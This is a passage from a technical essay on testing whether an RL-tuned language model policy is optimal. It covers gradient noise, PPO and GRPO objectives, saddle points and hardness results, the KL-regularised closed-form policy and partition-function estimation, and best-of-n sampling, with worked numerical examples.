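| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM's ranking, scores closer together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

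After one pass through the prompts, the variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the increase in ArmoRM's score. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had correlations of −0.76 and −0.28 with the same increases. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of them built to rank answers perfectly but give them similar scores, so the negative signs may not generalise. Still, training on that model raised ArmoRM's score much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. During the first two passes, training on some of the less accurate models raised it faster than training on ArmoRM itself.

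A policy can also move into a flat region during training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied a softmax policy over whole answers with exact gradients. The best answer scored 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre answer started out much more likely than the best one, the policy first moved almost all its probability to the mediocre answer, and the best answer became rarer. Nearly every sample then scored 0.8, so the gradient almost vanished. They proved that the resulting delay grows without limit as the initial probability of the best answer shrinks. The two-letter model stalled in the same way, with aa as the mediocre answer.

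Shang and colleagues found a similar effect in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier than the other and each earned half a point, the model sometimes learned only the easy one. If every answer earns half a point, the gradient is zero even though the model gets only half the maximum reward. Giving a point only when an answer satisfies both constraints could avoid this.

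### Noise in the estimate

So far the gradients have been exact. A real one is an average over sampled answers, and with billions of weights the small errors in its entries add up to a long vector. If $\hat g_B$ is an unbiased estimate from $B$ independent answers and $g$ is the true gradient, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_B\|^2 = \|g\|^2 + \frac{V}{B},$$

where $V$ is the total variance of the estimate from one answer, summed over all weights. The measured norm is therefore too large on average, and at an exact stationary point it consists entirely of noise.

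The gradient norms that developers log during training seem to be mostly noise. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems using GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several answers to the same prompt. They used eight answers per prompt. Between 64 and 1,024 prompts per batch, the median norm scaled as the batch size to the power −0.468, where pure noise would give −0.5. Doubling the batch from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts multiplied the norm by 0.823, where pure noise would give 0.707. If these medians follow the formula above, noise still made up nearly half of the squared norm at 4,096 prompts, or about 33,000 answers. A developer can therefore make the logged gradient much smaller just by using larger batches.

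The direction is uncertain too. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, approximate the expected cosine between the estimated and the true gradient by

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance $V$ divided by the squared norm of the average estimate, and $c$ is the cosine for an infinitely large batch. For GRPO on a simulated running robot, the measured noise scale ranged from 144 for episodes of 5 actions to 4,032 for episodes of 200 actions. With an unbiased estimate and a noise scale of 4,032, a batch of 4,096 episodes gives an expected cosine of about 0.71. A reliable reference gradient for these tasks required about two million episodes, even though the policy was a network with only two layers.

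As training approaches a stationary point where answers still differ in score, the true gradient shrinks but the variance does not, so the noise scale grows. Each halving of the gradient then quadruples the batch size needed to detect it.

Computing gradients on two independent batches and taking their inner product removes the upward bias in the norm, because the average of this product is exactly $\|g\|^2$. Comparisons between gradients are still noisy in practice. *GradAlign* (2026) twice estimated how well the gradients of individual training problems aligned with a validation gradient, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and fresh samples each time. It reports that the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.30 with 32 answers per problem, and 0.79 with 512.

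With enough samples, this approach could show that the gradient of the expected reward is smaller than some threshold, but training software usually computes the gradient of a different function.

### What training software computes instead

PPO collects answers with the current policy, then makes several updates on the same batch. If $w$ is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its probability when PPO sampled it, and $A$ is its advantage, PPO maximises the average of

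$$\min\big\{wA,\; \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big\},$$

where clip keeps the ratio within the stated limits. Once an answer with a positive advantage has become more than $\epsilon$ more likely in relative terms, it contributes no gradient until PPO draws the next batch. The gradient of this clipped objective can therefore be zero while the expected reward is still rising.

Razin and colleagues proved in 2023 that the two gradients differ by at most $12L\kappa/\epsilon$ times the total variation distance between the old and new policies. This distance is the largest difference in the probability the two policies assign to any set of answers. Before the first update on a batch, the policies are the same and so are the gradients, which makes that the right time to measure. The bound also implies that PPO's gradients vanish in the same way on prompts whose answers get similar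 scores.

PPO usually also uses a critic, a second network that predicts values, to estimate advantages. If wrong predictions from the critic replace part of the actual reward, the gradient estimate is biased, and larger batches don't remove the bias. The estimate could then average to zero at a policy where the true gradient is not zero. In the running-robot task, Wei and colleagues found that GRPO's average gradient was better aligned with the true gradient than that of any PPO version they tested.

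GRPO, which has no critic, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, point out that a prompt contributes exactly zero gradient if all answers in its group receive the same reward. If rewards are right-or-wrong and the model succeeds with probability $p$, this happens to a group of $G$ answers with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time therefore gets zero gradient from about 92 percent of its groups of eight.

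Some training methods discard these prompts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes how DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops every group whose rewards have a standard deviation of zero. Before training began, Li and colleagues removed the problems that their model always or never solved. This saves computation, but a gradient measured on the remaining problems can't show whether the model could do better on those it never solves, where it may have the most room to improve.

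Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the objective. For one prompt with right-or-wrong rewards and very large groups, GRPO follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$, but both have the same stationary points. When many prompts share the same model weights, GRPO emphasizes those with a success rate near 0 or 1, so gains on some prompts and losses on others can cancel at a different policy.

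Dividing by the standard deviation can hide a flat objective when the scores come from a learned reward model, which rarely gives ties. A group with scores of 0.500 and 0.501 produces advantages as large as one with scores of 0 and 1, so GRPO's gradient can be large when the true gradient is tiny. When all the scores in a group do tie, GRPO's gradient is zero even if the true gradient is not. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in a prompt's normalised gradient has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out the division improved both the quality and the diversity of answers when training used a Bradley–Terry reward model.

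### Saddles and curvature

Even an exact gradient of zero for the right objective doesn't establish a local optimum. Suppose the two-letter network has one weight per position: $p$ is the probability that the first letter is a, and $u$ the probability that the second is a, whatever the first was. The expected reward is

$$J = 1 - 0.6p - u + 1.1pu.$$

Both derivatives are zero at $p = 10/11$ and $u = 6/11$, where the expected reward is 0.455. Changing either probability alone leaves the reward the same. Raising both or lowering both by 0.05 increases it by 0.003, while raising one and lowering the other reduces it. This is a saddle point, and a search that changed one weight at a time would miss both ways to improve.

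Second derivatives can show that a point with zero gradient is not a local maximum. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. If the gradient is zero and any eigenvalue is positive, the point is not a local maximum. If all the eigenvalues are negative, it is one. If some are zero and none are positive, the test is inconclusive, because the answer depends on higher derivatives, such as the third or fourth.

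At the saddle above, the eigenvalues are 1.1 and −1.1, so it is not a local maximum. For a language model, this test will usually be inconclusive at best. Adding the same constant to all the inputs to a softmax changes no probability, so some directions in weight space leave the policy unchanged and have zero curvature. The eigenvalues can therefore never all be negative. These directions don't prevent the model from being locally optimal, but one would have to separate them from directions that are flat only to second order.

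The Hessian is also too large to store, since for ten billion weights it has $10^{20}$ entries. Software can compute the product of the Hessian and a vector without storing the matrix, and these products can be used to search for the most positive eigenvalue. However, each product is noisy when it is estimated from sampled answers.

Low reward variance also weakens this test, because the higher derivatives shrink along with the gradient. At the original two-letter policy, the largest positive curvature is about 0.0002. The natural gradient would show the value of the second b much more clearly, but Razin and colleagues consider it impractical for large language models because it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight.

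### Why the general problem is hard

When the second derivatives are inconclusive, checking local optimality can be extremely hard. Suppose an objective with two weights is

$$J(u_1,u_2) = -u_1^4 - u_2^4 + 3u_1^2u_2^2.$$

At the origin, the gradient and Hessian are both zero. Changing either weight alone lowers $J$, but changing both by 0.1 raises it by 0.0001. With many weights and a similar term for each pair, raising $J$ may require a particular combination of changes, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of weights.

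Katta Murty and Santosh Kabadi proved in 1987 that deciding whether a point is a local optimum is co-NP-hard for polynomials of this kind. An efficient method that worked on all of them would imply that P equals NP. Tian and So (2023) recount in *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* that the 1987 result also covers quadratic objectives with simple constraints. A nearby point with a higher value is still a short, easily checked refutation, but no equally short proof that such a point doesn't exist is known to work in every case. The hardness result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that the trained weights of any actual language model are hard to check.

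In *Efficiently testing local optimality and escaping saddles for ReLU networks*, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) designed a usually efficient test of local optimality for supervised training of small networks. The networks have one hidden layer and use the ReLU activation, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Because of the kink at zero, the loss can have different slopes in different directions. If $M$ training examples lie exactly on kinks, up to $2^M$ differently shaped pieces of the loss can meet at one setting of the weights. Yun and colleagues showed that a number of comparisons proportional to $M$ is enough to check the slopes on all the pieces.

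Their test then examines the curvature in the directions where the slope is zero. It either shows that the point is a local minimum of the loss, shows that the point meets the second-order necessary conditions, or finds a direction that reduces the loss. For $p$ weights, the easy case uses an iterative method that takes on the order of $p^2$ operations per step. The hard case takes on the order of $p^3 + L^3 2^L$, where $L$ now counts the examples on kinks that produce flat directions. In Yun and colleagues' experiments, $L$ was zero or very small. But for ten billion weights, $p^3$ is $10^{30}$. The test also needs the exact loss on a fixed dataset, whereas expected reward is an average over more answers than anyone could score.

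Tian and So illustrate another limitation of the test with the function $|x|$. The test detects the minimum only at exactly $x = 0$, which training will practically never hit. At $x = 0.001$ the slope is still 1, so the size of the gradient does not show that the minimum is near. Tian and So developed a version for two-layer networks that, under certain conditions, also detects points sufficiently close to a stationary one.

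For general functions made of linear pieces, they proved that even the first-order test is co-NP-hard. Ye (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses*, showed that the test remains hard even with few weights. Under a standard assumption about finding groups of mutually connected points in a graph, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the number of weights. Many language models, including Meta's Llama 3, avoid this obstacle because their activation functions are smooth, so the gradient exists everywhere. Murty and Kabadi's result still applies to smooth objectives in general, because their polynomials are smooth.

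## Can the gap be computed when there is a KL penalty?

Tests based on gradients and curvature compare a policy with its close neighbours. When the objective includes a KL penalty, we can instead compare the policy with the best possible one, which has an exact formula. With this formula, we can write the optimality gap as a KL divergence. The gap is hard to compute because one term is a sum over every possible answer.

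### The best policy in closed form

Fix a prompt $x$ and treat each whole answer as a single action. Let $J_\beta(\pi;x)$ be the regularised objective for this prompt alone. The expected reward is linear in the answer probabilities and the penalty is strictly convex in them, so the objective is strictly concave. It therefore has exactly one maximum, which is not true of the same objective as a function of a network's weights. *EXACT* (2026) derives the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which enforces that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

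$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta+\lambda=0.$$

Since $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every answer, the best probability must be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Dividing by the total gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

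The sum $Z(x)$ is known as the partition function. It is also the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers sampled from the reference policy.

Here is the calculation for a prompt with only three possible answers and $\beta=0.2$:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Product | Best probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.342 |
| Second | 0.09 | 0.2 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 0.093 |
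| Third | 0.01 | 1 | 148.4 | 1.484 | 0.565 |

The products add up to $Z=2.629$. The best policy gives the third answer more than half the time, but it gives the worthless first answer a third of the time, because avoiding it further would increase the KL penalty by more than it would raise the expected reward. With $\beta=1$ the best policy would give the third answer 2.6 percent of the time, and with $\beta=0.1$ it would do so 99.3 percent of the time.

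### The gap as a divergence

Taking logarithms in the formula for the best policy and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

If we put this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J_\beta(\pi;x)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the best achievable value is $\beta\log Z(x)$ and the optimality gap is $\beta$ times the divergence from the policy to the best policy. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) uses this identity to measure how good a policy is after training on human comparisons. The identity gives the gap exactly, with no mismatch coefficient or factor for answer length, whereas Ju and Lan's advantage gap function only bounds the gap from above and below.

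In the example, $\beta\log Z$ is $0.2\times\log 2.629=0.193$. The reference policy pays no penalty and earns 0.028 on average, so its gap is 0.165.

Suppose a policy never gives the third answer and divides its probability between the other two in the best proportions, 0.786 and 0.214. Its objective is 0.027, slightly below that of the reference policy, and its gap is 0.166. The divergence gives the same gap, because the best policy gives the first two answers with a total probability of 0.435, and $-0.2\log 0.435$ is 0.166.

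The same calculation shows that when $\beta$ is small, a policy with a small gap may still differ greatly from the best policy. A policy that omits half of the best policy's outputs, measured by probability, and is otherwise proportional to it has a gap of $\beta\log 2$. This is 0.14 at $\beta=0.2$ but 0.007 at $\beta=0.01$, a value used in recent work on maths problems.

The gap also depends on the reference policy, which some methods replace during training. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, reset it to the current policy every 160 updates. They show that $T$ perfectly solved rounds at $\beta$ give the same result as one round at $\beta/T$ from the original reference. Resetting raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 33 to 47 percent, but a gap of zero lasts only until the next reset. If the best policy in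 the three-answer example becomes the new reference, the best achievable value rises to 0.887. The unchanged policy now incurs no KL penalty and scores 0.583, so its gap rises from 0 to 0.304.

### Checking that adjusted rewards are constant

For the best policy, rearranging the formula for the reward shows that the adjusted reward

$$R_\pi(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

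equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ for every answer $y$. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, call this generation consistency and train a model by reducing the variance of its adjusted rewards. As a test of optimality it is remarkably cheap. One needs the score of an answer and its probability under two models, all of which are available, and $Z$ does not come into it. If two answers to the same prompt have different adjusted rewards, moving a little probability from the lower to the higher one improves the objective, so the policy is not the best possible.

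Passing the test on the policy's own samples is much weaker evidence. The policy that never gives the third answer has an adjusted reward of 0.027 for each of the other two, so the variance is exactly zero however many answers we sample, but its gap is 0.166. Tang and colleagues' theorem rules this case out by assuming that the policy gives nonzero probability to every answer the reference policy can give.

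A language model with a softmax output formally satisfies that assumption, since it never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but this doesn't help much in practice. If the policy gives the third answer with probability $10^{-6}$, the adjusted reward of that answer is 2.84, far from 0.027, but there is only about a 1 percent chance that ten thousand samples from the policy would include it.

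It is better to take the answers from a source other than the policy being tested, because the condition has to hold for every answer. In the example, a hundred samples from the reference policy include the third answer with probability 0.63, and three hundred include it with probability 0.95. One could also test answers written by people, by a stronger model or by a search procedure. Any of these answers can show that the policy is not optimal, and correcting the answer's probability can close much of the gap even if the policy almost never gives that answer. In the example, redistributing probability between the first and third answers alone would recover 0.153 of the gap of 0.166.

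The spread of the adjusted rewards also contains the size of the gap. Zhang and Zhang prove that if the policy gives every answer some probability, its gap is exactly

$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{R_\pi(x,y)/\beta}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R_\pi(x,y)\big].$$

When the adjusted rewards vary by much less than $\beta$, the gap is close to their variance divided by $2\beta$. Otherwise, this approximation can be very inaccurate. For the reference policy in the example, it gives 0.032 instead of 0.165.

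Estimating both averages from a group of sampled answers gives an estimate of the gap that is too low on average. Zhang and Zhang show that its expected value is zero for a single answer, never falls as the group grows, and approaches the true gap in the limit. For the reference policy, the estimate averages 0.043 with groups of 8 answers, the size they use in training, and about 0.13 with groups of 100. The loss in their training logs is an even less direct measure of the gap, because they rescale it and keep only groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

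If the answers come from a different policy, the corresponding expression still bounds the gap once we multiply it by the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for any answer. This bound can be very loose. For the policy that gives the third answer once in a million times, the bound computed with answers from the reference policy is 4.4, while the true gap is 0.166.

### Estimating the partition function

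The other way to compute the gap is to find $\beta\log Z$ and subtract the policy's own objective. The policy's objective is easy to estimate, since it is the average adjusted reward over the policy's samples. The obvious estimate of $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over $N$ answers from the reference policy:

$$\hat Z=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}.$$

The estimate $\hat Z$ is right on average, but because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of $\log\hat Z$ is at most $\log Z$. An estimate that is too low makes the gap look smaller than it is, which could lead someone to conclude wrongly that a policy is nearly optimal.

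In the example, a hundred samples miss the third answer with probability 0.37. If they contain the first answer 91 times and the second 9 times, $\beta\log\hat Z$ is 0.029 instead of 0.193, and the policy that never gives the third answer seems to have a gap of 0.002. The error can't be detected from the spread of the samples, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval for $Z$ of 1.06 to 1.25 when the true value is 2.63. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, warn against judging such estimates by their empirical variance.

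Large overestimates of $Z$ are rare. Since $\hat Z$ is never negative and averages to $Z$, the chance that it exceeds $20Z$ is at most 5 percent. So with 95 percent confidence, $\beta\log Z$ is at least $\beta\log\hat Z-\beta\log 20$, and at $\beta=0.01$ the term $\beta\log 20$ is only about 0.03. Sampling can therefore show with confidence that a policy has a large gap, even if the maximum score is unknown.

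How many samples would an accurate estimate take? Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the answer is roughly

$$N\approx e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

$\hat Z$ is probably close to $Z$ when the sample count is well above this number, and probably too small when it is well below. How far above is enough depends on how much the logarithm of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ varies among the best policy's answers. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the usual short statement of the result omits this condition. The condition matters in the three-answer example, where the divergence of 1.95 suggests 7 samples, but 7 samples nearly always miss the third answer. The full theorem guarantees an average relative error of at most 35 percent with about 450 samples.

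The divergence tends to grow with the length of the answer. Suppose answers have 200 letters, the reference policy writes a or b with equal probability, and each b earns 0.005:

| $\beta$ | How often the best policy writes b | Divergence from the reference policy | Approximate number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 62% | 6.1 | 430 |
| 0.005 | 73% | 22.2 | 4 billion |

The theorem gives these thresholds only to within a factor of about 30 in the first row and 500 in the second. Even so, halving $\beta$ turns an easy calculation into an infeasible one. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy becomes the reference policy restricted to its top-scoring answers, and the number of samples needed becomes one over the probability of drawing such an answer. Huang and colleagues average this quantity over prompts in their measure of response coverage.

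One can also draw the samples from the tuned policy and correct for the difference by averaging $e^{R_\pi/\beta}$. The exponent in the required number of samples is then the divergence from the best policy to the tuned one. If training has worked, this divergence is small and few samples are enough, but we are computing the gap to find out whether it has worked. A tuned policy that has lost the third answer is a far worse source of samples than the reference policy. Drawing half the samples from the tuned policy and half from the reference policy avoids the worst case, because it takes at most about twice as many samples as using only the better of the two.

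### Right-or-wrong rewards

The estimate is simpler when an automatic checker gives each answer 1 or 0. If the reference policy succeeds with probability $v$, then

$$\beta\log Z=\beta\log\big(1-v+v\,e^{1/\beta}\big),$$

so the only unknown is $v$. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, estimate this value for every training prompt from eight answers of the reference policy, then train the model towards it. They prove that the bias shrinks quickly with more samples as long as $v$ is bounded away from zero.

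Their experiments use $\beta=0.5$ for the estimate and $\beta=0.001$ for training. The larger value makes the estimate smoother, and the method matched or beat standard methods on most of their tests. But the estimate would be wrong as a measure of the gap, because the best achievable value depends on $\beta$. For a prompt that the reference policy solves one time in ten, that value is 0.25 at $\beta=0.5$ and 0.998 at $\beta=0.001$.

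*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) observes that at very small $\beta$, the estimate is close to the highest reward in the sample. A single correct answer then narrows the best achievable value to a small range. If one answer in a hundred is correct, $v$ is at least 0.0005 with 95 percent confidence, which at $\beta=0.001$ puts the best achievable value between 0.992 and 1. If all hundred answers are wrong, $v$ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.03, and the best achievable value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.997. Brantley and colleagues' algorithm has an option to drop prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong, which saves training time but removes the prompts on which the gap is unknown.

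### What an upper bound would take

A certificate needs an upper bound on $\beta\log Z$, so it has to allow for answers that nobody has sampled. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, explain how much it must allow. With $N\ge 2$ samples, there is at least a one-in-four chance of missing an event that has probability $1/N$. If the missed event is an answer with the highest possible score $r_{\max}$, it alone contributes $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/N$ to $Z$. A bound that is right with high confidence, whatever the unseen answers score, can therefore be no lower than

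$$r_{\max}-\beta\log N.$$

Getting a bound half a point below the maximum score takes at least $e^{0.5/\beta}$ samples, which is about 12 at $\beta=0.2$, 150 at $\beta=0.1$ and $5\times10^{21}$ at $\beta=0.01$. The calculation also assumes that $r_{\max}$ is known, but an ordinary reward model has no built-in upper limit.

It does not help to avoid the logarithm. Zhang and Zhang's proof uses the fact that for any number $\nu$,

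$$\beta\log Z\;\le\;\nu+\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{(r(x,y)-\nu)/\beta}\big]-1\Big).$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary average, so sampling estimates it without bias. But the same rare answers dominate the average, so a sample that misses them still underestimates it.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) shows that the estimate of $\log Z$ from a set of ordinary samples is too low on average, and that adding one exact sample from the best policy makes it too high on average. In the three-answer example, with sets of a hundred, $\beta\log\hat Z$ averages 0.16 without the exact sample and 0.22 with it. The true value is 0.193.

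The usual way to get an exact sample is rejection sampling, which draws an answer from the reference policy and keeps it with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$. In the example this takes 56 draws on average. Rejection sampling again requires knowing the maximum reward, and if the assumed maximum is too low, the accepted answers no longer follow the best policy's distribution.

Zhao and colleagues used these bounds to measure how far small tuned models were from their best policies. In one task, the reward was the logarithm of a classifier's probability that a story was toxic. This reward cannot exceed zero, so rejection sampling worked. Their $\beta$ was effectively 1, so the gap equals the divergence. A model tuned with PPO to write toxic stories had a gap of 0.98. In a second task, GPT-2 Medium tuned with PPO to write one-star reviews had a gap of 1.04.

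In the third task, the model had to write 15 tokens that led up to 10 given ones. Exact samples are easy to get here, because when the reference policy writes 25 tokens, the first 15 are an exact sample from the best policy for the last 10. PPO's average gap on this task was 19.4, so the model was very far from the optimum. These experiments measure the quantity that a certificate would have to bound, but they rely on rewards with a known maximum or on tasks built so that exact samples are available.

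### One token at a time

The theory also works at the level of single tokens. Define a soft value $V$ that equals the score for a complete answer and otherwise satisfies

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{V(s\,a)/\beta}.$$

This is the Bellman equation with a weighted, smoothed maximum in place of the ordinary one. Working back from the complete answers gives $V(x)=\beta\log Z(x)$ at the prompt. The best policy writes token $a$ in state $s$ with probability

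$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(V(s\,a)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

Rafailov and colleagues derive an equivalent form, and Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, write it with the reference policy explicit. They also note that penalising each token and penalising the whole answer are equivalent without discounting, because the per-token divergences add up to the divergence for the answer.

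The same addition applies to the gap:

$$J_\beta(\pi^*;x)-J_\beta(\pi;x)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The average is over states that the policy itself visits. In the performance difference lemma, which has no penalty, the states come from the rival policy, which is why coverage matters so much there. With the penalty, we can test the policy along its own answers, but only if we know what the best policy would do at each state. That depends on the soft values of every possible next token, including tokens the policy never generates, so coverage is still a problem when we estimate these values.

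The two-letter model shows both effects when the original policy is its own reference and $\beta$ is 0.1, as in the earlier case. After an initial b, the original policy's expected reward is 0.010, but the soft value is 0.540, higher than the 0.499 after an initial a. The best policy starts with b 1.5 percent of the time, and when it does, it writes another b 99.6 percent of the time. The original policy rarely reaches the state after b, but that state accounts for 92 percent of its gap of 0.006.

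Good approximations of the soft values make sampling far more efficient. Zhao and colleagues train a network to predict them and use it to steer the model towards promising text. The estimate of $Z$ remains unbiased even if the predictions are poor. One test counted only stories to which the classifier assigned more than a 99 percent probability of being toxic. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of attempts to produce one such story. The steered model gave tight bounds on $\log Z$ with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the unsteered one. Without an exact sample, however, better steering only raises the lower bound.

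In principle, approximate values could also provide an upper bound. If a function $U$ is at least the score on every complete answer, and in every state satisfies

$$U(s)\ge\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{U(s\,a)/\beta},$$

then working back from the complete answers shows that $U(x)\ge\beta\log Z(x)$. This is easier to satisfy than the corresponding condition without a penalty, because $U$ may rise when a token is added, provided that the reference policy rarely writes that token. For the 200-letter answers, $U$ can be the reward so far plus a fixed amount for each remaining letter, which gives the exact value of 0.62 at $\beta=0.005$ where sampling would take billions of answers. A learned reward model has no such simple structure, and someone would have to prove the inequality for every possible text.

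A token-level test also has to use a reward that was fixed in advance, because any language model is the best policy for some reward on tokens, as Rafailov and colleagues show. For instance, if we define the reward of an answer as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the adjusted reward is zero for every answer, so $\pi$ is optimal no matter which policy we started with.

### When the network cannot represent the best policy

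The closed form gives the best probability distribution over answers, but there may be no setting of the model's weights that produces it. Theoretical work often assumes that such a setting exists. For example, *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* assumes that the best regularised policy belongs to the class of policies being considered, and Han and colleagues make a similar assumption.

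There is good reason to doubt it, because a network must account for the scores of all the answers that could follow to give the first token the right probability. Zhao and colleagues describe the best distribution as non-causal because it depends on a sum over continuations, which is intractable. This difficulty is easy to miss in the formula, which multiplies the probability of a complete answer by a factor that depends on its score.

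Suppose a prompt asks for a factor of the product of two 300-digit primes, and a correct factor earns a reward of 1. A reference policy that writes 300 random digits succeeds about once in $10^{300}$ attempts. At $\beta=0.001$, the weight $e^{1/\beta}$ on correct answers is about $10^{434}$, so the best distribution answers correctly almost every time and has a value of 0.31. A model that cannot factor the number has a gap of about 0.31, and no known training method would close it.

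A gap of zero therefore proves that the policy is the best possible, whatever the network. A positive gap is the sum of two parts: how far the best policy the network can represent falls short of the best distribution, and how far the tuned policy falls short of the network's best policy. The identity gives this sum but not the two parts separately.

We can learn about the second part by comparing two trained policies. This doesn't require $Z$, because $\beta\log Z$ cancels when we subtract one gap from the other. On the task of writing text that leads up to given tokens, Zhao and colleagues also tuned a model with DPG, which learns from samples of the best distribution. The DPG model's gap was 13.3, compared with 19.4 for PPO. PPO therefore had not reached the optimum, and at least 6.1 of its gap could be avoided by a policy that training can find.

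## Can search find better answers than the tuned policy gives?

One way to show that a tuned policy is not optimal is to train a second policy that does better. Search can provide similar evidence without more training. It uses extra computation on a prompt to look for an answer that scores higher than the ones the policy usually writes. Finding one is evidence only that the policy is not optimal for the objective that the search improved, and the higher-scoring answer may not be better.

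### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest search is best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. That answer scores at least as high as the first one drawn, so the expected reward cannot fall. It rises whenever the policy's answers to the prompt vary in score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 answers scores about 1.77 above the mean on average.

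The gain from best-of-n is a lower bound on the optimality gap for the raw objective. However, two sampled answers to the same prompt with different scores already prove that the policy falls short, because a policy that maximises the raw expected reward gives only top-scoring answers. The gain also doesn't show that the network could do as well in a single attempt, because best-of-n uses the reward model to choose between attempts.

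Win rates can be even less informative. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best of $n$ answers beats a fresh answer from the same policy at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 94 percent for $n=16$. When answers rarely repeat and scores rarely tie, the win rate is close to this limit for any policy, because the fresh answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the $n+1$ answers. So a 94 percent win rate under the reward model can't distinguish a well-tuned policy from an untuned one.

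### The cost under a KL penalty

The best policy for the regularised objective also gives answers with different scores, so best-of-n sampling raises its expected reward too. But because that policy already maximises the regularised objective, best-of-n lowers it by $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the original policy.

To calculate the divergence, let $u$ be the share of the policy's answers that score below a given answer. If answers practically never repeat, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw, and for the best of $n$ draws it has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is then

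$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=16$ this is 1.84, so at $\beta=0.1$ best-of-16 lowers the objective of an optimal policy by about 0.18.

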